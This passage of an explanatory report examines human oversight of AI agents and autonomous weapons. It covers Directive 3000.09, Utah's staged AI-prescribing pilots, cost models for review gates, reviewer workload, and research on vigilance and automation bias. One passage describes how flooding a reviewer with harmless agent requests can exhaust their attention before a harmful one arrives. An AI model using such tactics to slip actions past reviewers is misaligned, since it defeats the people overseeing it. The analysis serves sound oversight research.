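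The most important distinction in the directive is between semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, and weapons that select targets themselves. An operator may select a group, but it must be a specific one, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than any tank of a given model. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find possible targets, rank them, time the shot and guide itself to the target.

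A proposed autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive it. Both panels include the Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are some autonomous ones, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle, provided they target equipment, such as incoming missiles. The exemption for these defensive systems follows the same reasoning as Ghanem's rule that a step should run under supervision if a competent reviewer would be too slow.

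### How much freedom the commander has

A commander can't turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without permission. Directive 3000.09 requires the combatant commanders, who direct US forces in a region or for a particular function, to keep each weapon within its approved use. The senior officials must approve any change that would take a weapon outside the exemptions. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets can also require a new review. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review, but only four senior officials may request a waiver, and combatant commanders are not among them.

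This resembles the administrator's ceiling in Agent Control Plane, and it leaves the commander considerable freedom. The directive requires operators to have the training and displays they need to make an informed decision, but it sets no minimum time for examining a target and no limit on how many targets one person may approve. An operator who approves fifty recommendations in ten minutes has still "selected" the targets, so the weapon would count as semi-autonomous even if the operator studied none of them.

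America's allies also use broad wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American phrase with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". All three phrases let a commander adjust the degree of review to the situation, but they also make it hard to prove that a particular review was inadequate.

### Planning software may fall outside the directive

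Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and autonomous systems that "are not weapon systems". It refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system".

An AI agent that only reads intelligence and writes a list of recommended targets might therefore be outside the directive. But the directive could also be read to cover it, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to identify, prioritise and suggest targets. If the agent is part of the weapon, the rules on testing, training and displays would apply to it, but the senior review would not as long as an operator selects the targets. Under either reading, software could recommend every target in a campaign without senior officials having reviewed it under this directive.

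Software that sends data straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, as in Palantir's example, is harder to treat as separate from the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a more modest update to the existing definitions.

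Planning software outside the directive is still subject to the law of war and to the Pentagon's AI principles, which require "appropriate levels of judgment and care". But Congress's auditors found that the office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

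### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the text every year. The White House memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and for consistency with a general policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. That policy also requires AI systems to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force, and a system could meet its definition of controllable with a person on the loop who approves nothing beforehand.

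Trump argues for faster adoption, saying that earlier administrations slowed it with bureaucracy while competitors fielded autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. He also argues that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months and has to take account of what adversaries are developing. The speed of change is a good reason to review the policy annually, but it doesn't settle whether a new version should require more or less human approval.

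Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the directive's human-judgment requirement a long-standing source of friction between fast purchasing and legal and ethical review, and expects that the update may relax it for lower-risk systems. Outsiders can't easily check how much delay the reviews cause. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon could not comment on the process for any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Without public figures on how many weapons the officials have reviewed, rejected or delayed, supporters and critics of a faster process can show little about its effects.

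Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, objected to the deadline a week after Trump set it. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision of the directive could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He added that an adversary might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident, because the host country could then restrict American bases or flights. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". The last item would bring planning software into the discussion even if the directive doesn't cover it.

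Gallego had no new text to examine, so he was objecting to changes he feared. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version under President Joe Biden, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, and that the existing directive was written to adapt to new technology. But he also thought Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

### What the Senate proposed

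The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill, finished on 10 June, would turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" from a Pentagon policy into a legal requirement. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep human authority over lethal force.

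According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control. It would also make the Pentagon keep records of the data and logic behind each system's choice of targets, and collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. It would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and for that one kind of action it comes close to the "forbidden" setting in commercial tools.

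For most other uses of force, the draft requires that a person be able to intervene, which is called on-the-loop control. The records could help an investigator find out why the software recommended a target. They would be less useful for finding out whether the person who approved it had looked at the evidence, unless the Pentagon also recorded what was on that person's screen and for how long.

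The draft might also cover some of the planning software that the directive leaves out. According to NOTUS, it would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it doesn't specify what that judgment involves. The committee wanted the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work against realistic enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

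### Whether a new directive exists

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of early December, there appears to be no public report of a revised Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without publicity, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

The Pentagon is changing who manages autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October.

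The 2023 directive makes the heads of the military services, among others, responsible for designing weapons that allow human judgment and for certifying that operators are properly trained. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", so it could take over part of this work. Its approved mission is to build and sustain unmanned forces rapidly. The command might then be under pressure to field weapons quickly while deciding how much human review their design allows.

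## Theory: how a threshold could be chosen, and why it tends to slip

The online shop has to choose a figure for its refund limit, and a commander has to decide what level of human judgment is "appropriate". When the cost of a mistake can be measured in money, a short calculation can help by comparing the losses a review gate would prevent with the cost of running it.

### When a gate is worth having

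Suppose a proposed action has probability p of being harmful, and a harmful action causes a loss L. Without human review, the average loss per action is p × L. If a reviewer catches a share d of harmful actions, review reduces that average by p × d × L.

Every review also takes staff time and delays the work, which together cost c. Reviewers sometimes reject an action that was fine. If they reject a share f of harmless actions, and each wrong rejection loses a benefit B, this costs (1 − p) × f × B on average. Review therefore pays when:

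p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

Suppose 5% of the agent's proposed refunds are wrong, the clerk catches 90% of those, and the shop can't recover money it refunds by mistake. A review costs $1.50 for three minutes of the clerk's time and $0.50 for the customer's annoyance at waiting, or $2 in total. The clerk also rejects 2% of good refunds, and each of these rejections costs $20 in further complaints and lost business.

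The gate then costs $2.38 per refund. On a $200 refund it saves $9.00 on average, so it is worth having. On a $30 refund it saves only $1.35. The break-even point is about $53, close to the shop's $50 limit, but it changes a lot if one of the assumptions changes.

| Change in the assumptions | Smallest refund worth reviewing |
|---|---|
| None | $53 |
| The clerk catches 45% of wrong refunds | $106 |
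| Only 1% of refunds are wrong | $266 |
| A clearer screen cuts the review to one minute | $31 |

If the clerk becomes careless, the break-even point rises, which seems to justify less review. The shop might do better to improve the screen.

The shop can't tell from the approval log alone which problem it has. Suppose the clerk rejects one $200 refund in every 200. The agent may be making one mistake in 200, which the clerk catches, or ten, of which the clerk misses nine. Either way, the gate saves $1 per refund and costs more than $2, so removing it looks sensible. But without the gate, the shop would lose $1 per refund in the first case and $10 in the second. To find out which case applies, the shop needs someone else to check a sample carefully.

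The formula is less useful when L is very large and p is tiny and uncertain, because a small error in p then changes the answer completely. It also requires all losses to be measured in the same unit. A commander can't sensibly put a dollar figure on killing a civilian, but d matters just as much in that decision.

### Errors that build on each other

The formula treats each action separately, but in an autonomy graph, one unreviewed mistake can cause others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm from an unreviewed action rise with the share of actions that nobody reviews. Without that effect, the best policy is to review every action if the expected harm exceeds the cost of review, and none otherwise. With it, reviewing only some actions can be best. In one example, the harm from a single action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, but the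 best policy is still to review about a fifth of actions. The parameters are illustrative, and the model counts no harm from reviewed actions, which amounts to assuming a perfect reviewer.

A threshold for single actions can also miss harm that accumulates. A fraudster who asks for ten refunds of $49 stays under the shop's threshold every time. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to undo, and the agent must stop for renewed authorisation when its total reaches a limit set by the commander. In a hypothetical mission, eight surveillance drones have budgets of 5 each but a shared budget of 25, so the group must stop before all eight have used up their own. This would catch the ten small refunds, but somebody still has to choose the scores and the limit. Sahoo illustrates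 the idea but does not test it.

### Twenty gates can catch more than two hundred

So far d has been fixed, but it probably falls as the number of prompts rises. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so each prompt about a harmless action uses up some of the attention needed for dangerous ones. A reviewer can read five requests carefully, but by the three-hundredth routine request may be clicking "approve" out of habit.

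Suppose the shop's agents take 200 actions a day. Twenty of them are risky, each with a 5% chance of losing $500. The other 180 each have a 1% chance of losing $50. The clerk catches 80% of the harmful actions when there are 20 prompts a day, but only 30% when there are 200.

| | Gates on the 20 risky actions | Gates on all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected daily loss behind the gates | $500 | $590 |
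| Share the clerk catches | 80% | 30% |
| Loss prevented | $400 | $177 |
| Cost of reviews at $2 each | $40 | $400 |

The 20 gates prevent more than twice as much loss as gating everything, at a tenth of the cost. Gating everything would prevent more only if the clerk still caught at least 68% of harmful actions. Experiments are needed to test whether real reviewers' catch rates fall this steeply.

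The shop also has to know which 20 actions are risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had reviewers label 125 agent actions and found only moderate agreement about which were risky (0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement). The shop can tolerate some misjudgment, since the gates would still prevent about $204 of loss if only ten of the 20 were on risky actions. An attacker who can make the agent send hundreds of harmless requests is a greater danger, because those requests can tire the reviewer before the harmful one arrives.

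Reviewers can skim for reasons other than tiredness. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review can be a rational choice, even for someone who means to be careful, when the consequences of a missed mistake feel remote. They may feel remote to the clerk because the shop bears most of the loss. The incentive to review carefully also weakens as the agent improves, since a clerk who finds one mistake in 200 requests gets less for the effort than one who finds ten. A drop in p can therefore lower d.

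Some people respond to too many prompts by turning off approval altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and linked 105 of them to problems with user review. In 80 of those, the user had turned on a mode that approved everything. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. These are all reports of trouble, so they can't show how often auto-approve goes well, or how much damage the same users would have prevented by answering hundreds of prompts.

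### How many cases a reviewer can handle

A company can check whether its reviewers have enough time by multiplying the number of requests per hour by the seconds each one needs. In the shop, 200 requests over an eight-hour day come to 25 an hour. At three minutes each, they need 4,500 seconds of review per hour, but one clerk has 3,600. Twenty requests a day would take an eighth of the clerk's time.

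Even a clerk who has just enough time will have a long queue, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, applies a standard queueing formula to this problem. With one clerk who takes three minutes per case on average, the formula gives these waits:

| Requests per hour | Share of the clerk's time needed | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
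| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 20 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently. Agents working on related tasks may send requests in bursts, which would make the waits longer.

*SARC* compares the wait with the time in which a decision can still make a difference. If the shop can recall a parcel only in the first half hour, a clerk's answer after 57 minutes comes too late. The designer then has to add reviewers, send them fewer cases or forbid the action. *SARC* also requires the software to refuse an action if nobody can answer in time, the opposite of HiveMQ's default. Its main practical point is that choosing a sensible threshold requires knowing how many reviewers there will be.

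A long queue at least makes the shortage of review time visible. If a manager insists that the clerk clear it, the clerk has 144 seconds for each request at 25 requests an hour, and 72 seconds at 50. The operator who approves fifty target recommendations in ten minutes has 12 seconds for each. The log still shows a human approval every time, so review can become a formality without anyone changing a setting.

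*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping each reviewer's workload to prevent this. The organisation plots daily workload against missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals, and sets the cap below the point where errors start to rise. Managers must then openly decide which cases go without review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that when the load exceeds a reviewer's limit, the software slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

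A cap can't keep the reviewed share constant if the work keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* shows that if demand for review grows at a steady rate and capacity doesn't, the share that reviewers can handle falls towards zero. For example, if an organisation has just enough reviewers for today's requests and the number of requests doubles each year, it can properly review half of them next year and an eighth in three years. It then needs more reviewers, or a reason to stop reviewing some kinds of action.

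### What a clean record shows

A common reason for letting a type of action skip review is that it has gone well so far. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of cases. If an agent fails at a true rate q and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − q)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once q exceeds about 3/n. After n cases without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, or 3% after 100 cases and 0.6% after 500.

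The shop can use this limit as p in the gate formula. With the earlier costs, it would need to see about 225 correct $200 refunds in a row before the gate cost more than it saved, even at this pessimistic failure rate. For $20,000 payments, it would need to see about 22,500. A track record long enough for one action may therefore be far too short for another.

The 3/n rule also assumes a single test whose length was chosen beforehand. Software that checks the record repeatedly gives a mediocre agent many chances to pass. In Agent Control Plane's graduation ladder, an agent that is right 88% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of scoring the 92% needed for Trusted on any given set of 50 grades. The software recalculates the score as new grades come in. Once the agent reaches 92%, by default it continues to meet the accuracy requirement until its score falls below 90%.

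### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In 2026, Utah approved a pilot that loosens review in stages. In the pilot, Nolla Health's AI system uses facial images and clinical data to choose acne treatments for adults from a preapproved list of creams and other topical drugs. The one-year pilot ends on 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stages differently, but its description may be a general outline for pilots of this kind.

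| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of AI Policy |
|---|---|---|
| First | A physician approves every prescription, for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| Second | The AI prescribes and a physician reviews the cases daily afterwards, for 500 patients | Physicians review weekly afterwards |
| Third | A physician reviews a sample each week | Physicians review at least 10% of cases each month |

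In Utah's version, a company may apply for the second stage only if physicians agreed with the AI in at least 95% of cases and the AI missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that blocks a prescription or sends the patient to a person, for example if the patient is pregnant or has severe acne.

If the system misses no hard stops in its first 100 patients, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share of patients with such a miss. After 500 patients with no misses, the bound would be 0.6%. But most patients may have no condition that should trigger a hard stop. If only ten of the first 100 do, and the system stops all ten, it could still miss as many as 26% of the patients it ought to stop, because the other 90 cases give the regulator almost no evidence about that rate.

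The 3/n rule doesn't apply to the agreement rate, because Utah allows some disagreement. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. If clinicians agreed in 95 of 100 cases, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 10%. A physician and the AI can also make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that a recommendation is right.

The limit is weaker if reviewers overlook errors. If they catch a share d of them, finding none in n cases limits the true error rate only to about 3/(n × d). If a physician notices half of all missed hard stops, the limit after 100 patients is 6% instead of 3%. An equally good second physician who works independently would lower it to 4%. The improvement could be much smaller if both physicians look at the AI's recommendation first, or if each relies on the other to be careful.

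In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, Utah's office says it expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI, compared with how often human reviewers disagree with one another. If physicians disagreed with each other in 8% of cases but with the AI in only 1%, they might be accepting its recommendations without much thought. The AI could also be making choices few physicians would object to, so the gap would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove a problem. The office also expects companies to publish the date of each move between stages and the results that justified it.

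Past cases are a poor guide if later ones are different. The first hundred people to sign up for an acne app may be healthier or better at taking photographs than later users, and an update to the AI model could make the old record largely irrelevant. Utah ran into a version of this problem in its pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs must reach 250 separately. Under the old rule, a group might have contributed only 25 of the 250, and a clean record in 25 cases is still consistent with a failure rate of about 12%.

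A third company, Legion Health, also needs a longer record to renew existing prescriptions than Nolla needs to start new treatments. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, a physician must approve Legion's first 250 requests, with agreement above 98%. Physicians then review the next 1,000 after the fact, with agreement above 99%, before the company moves to monthly samples. Nolla's system can start new treatments alone after only 100 patients, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. A wrong acne cream usually does less harm than a mistake with psychiatric medication, so a shorter first stage might be justified for Nolla, but 100 cases are too few to show much about rare errors.

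When Nolla's physicians review only a sample, errors can accumulate before anyone sees one. If they check a random 10% of prescriptions and recognise every error, about ten bad prescriptions will go out, on average, by the time they find the first. If they recognise only half the errors, about 20 will go out. Complaints might reveal the problem sooner. Under Utah's rules, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription.

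Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, objected to staged loosening in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), sent before the acne pilot, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". Staged loosening does have that effect. Utah's Medical Board has also raised concerns about supervision of the prescribing pilots. How much safety patients lose depends on how carefully physicians would have read the thousandth routine acne case if they still had to approve it.

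The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company's safety protocol part of the contract, and all the parties must sign any change. This should keep a busy company from quietly shortening a stage, though it can't stop physicians from spending less time on each case.

### Pressure from cost and workload

Settings and reviewing habits can also change without any calculation. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained this kind of change by describing work as taking place inside three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes out of business, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures move work towards the safety boundary.

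People notice cost and effort every day, but they may not know where the safety boundary is until they cross it. Having several layers of protection can make this worse, because weakening one has no visible effect while the others hold. In the shop, a manager might raise the refund limit from $50 to $75 during the Christmas rush and never lower it. The clerk might stop opening the order record because the agent has always found the right one. Each change saves time immediately, and the losses may not appear for months.

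If Rasmussen is right, we would expect organisations to loosen autonomy settings more often than they tighten them, and to loosen them fastest where reviewers are busiest. We would expect them to tighten settings mainly after an accident or a deliberate safety effort, then loosen them again as the old pressures return.

Loosening alone is weak evidence for the theory, because the agents are improving. When p falls, the gate formula also gives fewer reviews, and the safety boundary moves further away. A fair test would compare changes in the settings with an independent measure of the agent's errors. Teams that loosen only after errors have fallen may be making good decisions, but Rasmussen's explanation fits better if they loosen at the same rate whether or not errors have fallen.

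Rasmussen drew on accident investigations, including the investigation into the 1987 capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* near Zeebrugge, Belgium. Accidents can show how such pressures work, but not how many organisations faced the same pressures and stayed safe. Rasmussen thought making the boundary visible would help more than urging people to be careful. For agents, an organisation could do this by measuring how many errors its reviewers miss at different workloads, as *Flow-by-Flow* recommends.

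### When a warning becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a different process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. As early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers had found damage to the rubber rings meant to seal these joints, and it recurred on later flights.

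Vaughan found that engineers at NASA and its contractor analysed the damage, concluded that the joint had enough of a safety margin and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. Each flight that returned safely supported that conclusion, and the accepted damage became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The people involved mostly followed their organisation's rules, and each decision looked reasonable given the ones before it.

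The shuttle had completed 24 flights without a loss before the disaster, which by the 3/n rule is still compatible with a loss rate of about 12%. The damaged rings should also have made engineers less confident than the number of safe landings suggested, because that number included near misses.

Vaughan's account implies that standards for agents will loosen after harmless anomalies. Suppose an agent emails a customer's file to the wrong department, and a colleague deletes it. The team investigates, decides that sending files to the wrong department does little harm, and stops counting it as an error. When the agent later sends a file to an outside supplier, the team compares this with what it already accepts. The records would show a series of properly approved exceptions, with no obvious moment when someone broke a rule.

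The explanation would be wrong for a team that usually tightened its settings after a harmless anomaly. It would also be wrong if messages from the time showed that people knew the practice was unsafe and went ahead to meet a deadline. Vaughan considered this more cynical explanation for *Challenger* and rejected it. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because punishing rule-breakers does little if everyone has followed the rules. A team could instead keep its original definition of an error and regularly grade new cases against it.

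### Written rules and local practice

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighter pilots mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. They had reported radar contacts to an AWACS, a radar plane that coordinated aircraft in the area. Its crew had been in touch with the Black Hawks earlier but didn't warn the pilots that friendly helicopters were there.

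Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, examined the shootdown in *Friendly Fire* (2000). Written orders required fighters to sweep the area before other aircraft entered, but army helicopters often flew in first. The helicopters were also using an identification code meant for flights outside the zone, so they didn't answer correctly when the fighters checked it. These habits had caused no disaster before, because the helicopters and fighters rarely interacted.

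Snook called this practical drift, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Planners write rules for situations where several groups must coordinate closely. Most days don't require this, so each group adapts the rules to its own work. Eventually a situation does require close coordination, and each group acts as if the others were still following the original rules.

The fighter pilots' last safeguard was visual identification. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters, identified them as Iraqi and asked the second pilot to confirm. The second pilot replied "tally two", meaning he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took this as confirmation that they were Iraqi. The second pilot had not identified the helicopters, so the exchange only sounded like an independent check. About eight minutes passed between the first radar report and the shots.

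The same thing could happen in the shop. The clerk approves refunds without opening the orders because the manager audits them on Mondays, and the manager stops auditing because the clerk approves every large refund. The settings haven't changed, and each person's shortcut is safe as long as the other is still checking. Two physicians who both approve a prescription could come to rely on each other in the same way.

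Snook's theory predicts that practice will change while the written settings stay the same, especially in long quiet periods, and that the resulting failures will happen where one group depends on another's check. The theory would be weakened if audits found people still following the procedure after years without an incident, or if most failures began and ended within one team.

The Black Hawk case also shows how easily an investigator can mistake a bad design for drift. The army helicopters' radios could not use the fighters' anti-jamming mode, which would have been a problem even if nobody's habits had changed. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs to know how people worked at the beginning. A company that wants to detect drift in its reviewing would therefore have to record, from the first weeks an agent is in use, how long reviewers spend on a case and how many errors they catch.

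## Laboratory experiments on people supervising automation

Whether a human review step is worth having depends on the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches. Approval logs don't record that share, but laboratory experiments can measure it because the experimenter plants the errors. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1940s, mostly on people watching dials, radar screens and cockpit instruments.

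### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen searching for German submarines by radar missed more of them the longer they watched, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He had people watch a clock hand that ticked forward once a second and press a button when they saw it jump two steps at once. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*, the hand made about 12 double jumps in each half-hour, or one in every 150 ticks, and a session usually lasted two hours.

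People detect fewer rare events the longer they keep watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly. In many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

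Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a company that tells its reviewers to concentrate harder after a missed error may achieve little.

The clock is a poor model of an approval prompt in one respect, because a double jump is over in a moment while a prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline for signals that remain in view. The vigilance decrement therefore applies more directly to a person on the loop, such as the employee who glances down the shop's list of pending refunds, than to a clerk answering a queue of prompts.

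The National Academies review found that when harmless events go by more quickly, people detect fewer signals and their performance usually declines faster, even if signals make up the same share of events. An employee on the loop who watches ten agents instead of one would face a similar increase in the rate of events.

### Seeing less or reporting less

A reviewer who starts missing errors may have become worse at recognising them, or may have become more reluctant to reject anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have applied to vigilance since the early 1960s, separates the two. From the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F, which are the d and f of the gate formula, it calculates:

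sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling harmful from harmless actions, and a higher c means the reviewer needs more evidence before rejecting one. In this hypothetical example, a clerk's hit rate falls from 80% to 60% for two different reasons:

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
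|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Later, if the clerk is more reluctant to reject | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Later, if the clerk is worse at recognising errors | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A rest or a clearer screen might help a clerk who has become worse at recognising errors, but would help less if the clerk still recognises them just as well and has come to expect none.

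Psychologists still disagree about whether the vigilance decrement is caused by a growing reluctance to report signals or by a loss of sensitivity. A 1977 review found that people consistently became more reluctant to report signals, and that this often explained the whole decline. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity usually fell as well. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many participants raise almost no false alarms from the start. If the false-alarm rate is near zero, growing reluctance can lower only the hit rate, and the formula then shows a loss of sensitivity that may not have happened. Klein and Feltmate accept that this artefact is real but think it does not justify dismissing every finding of lost sensitivity.

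A company that tried to diagnose its own reviewers would have the same problem. If a clerk almost never rejects a good refund, the company learns very little about F.

### Rare errors

People detect signals more accurately and more quickly when signals are common. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people rows of six disks and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. Between 2% and 36% of the rows had a larger disk. When these rows were more common, people found a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms, so they seem to have been more reluctant to report a row when larger disks were rare.

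Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, tested a task closer to airport baggage screening. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Each image stayed up until the volunteer answered, so these results fit an approval queue better than Mackworth's do.

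Some of these misses may come from answering too quickly. In a 2007 experiment, Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and the tendency to miss rare targets mostly disappeared. Wolfe's group later used more realistic baggage images and found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. An undo button on an approval screen might let reviewers fix some slips, but it probably wouldn't help a reviewer who never noticed the error.

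Reluctance to report a rare target can also be sensible. If a share p of actions is harmful, the best policy is to reject an action only when the evidence favours "harmful" over "harmless" by at least this ratio:

(1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of 2 and considers both mistakes equally bad. If half of all actions are harmful, the ratio is 1, and the reviewer should catch 84% of the harmful actions and wrongly reject 16% of the others. If only 1% are harmful, the ratio is 99, and the reviewer following the best policy would catch only 10% of them.

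If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio returns to 1 and the reviewer should again catch 84% of harmful actions. But in every 1,000 actions, the reviewer would then reject about 157 harmless ones to catch eight of the ten harmful ones, which few managers would tolerate. A clerk who hears a complaint about every delayed refund, but nothing about the bad refunds that get through, will probably learn to approve almost everything.

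### Automation that rarely fails

In the experiments described so far, people searched for the signal themselves. Someone supervising automation instead has to notice when the machine misses it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a simple flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the system missed.

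In one experiment, some people supervised automation that always detected the same share of malfunctions, while others supervised automation whose reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes. People with the constant system caught only about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the changing system caught about four-fifths. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. This is automation complacency, which means monitoring a usually reliable machine too little to notice when it fails.

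When people had no steering or fuel to manage, they detected malfunctions very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. Reliability therefore impaired detection only when combined with a heavy workload. People with too much to do have to give less attention to something, and a machine that has been behaving predictably is an obvious candidate. A clerk whose only job is to review refunds may do much better than a programmer who approves an agent's commands while writing something else.

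Later research supports the finding about constant reliability. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), concluded that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People may therefore review an erratic agent more carefully than one that fails once a month.

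### Following the machine when it is silent or wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestions, or its lack of alerts, instead of checking other evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's recommendation although other information shows that it is wrong.

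Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The instruments were always right, and the students knew this.

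Students without the computer responded correctly to 97% of events. Students with the computer responded to only 59% of the events it failed to mention, although they had the same instruments. When the computer recommended something the instruments contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time.

These figures come only from the occasions when the computer was wrong. They show that adding a good aid can make a person's own checking much weaker, but not that people with a computer do worse overall, because it also helps them whenever it is right.

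Commission errors resemble a clerk's mistake at an approval gate, such as approving the agent's proposed $200 refund even though the order record shows that the parcel arrived on time. Omission errors resemble an employee's mistake with escalation, which is to assume that every case the agent didn't pass on is fine.

### Pilots, teams and training

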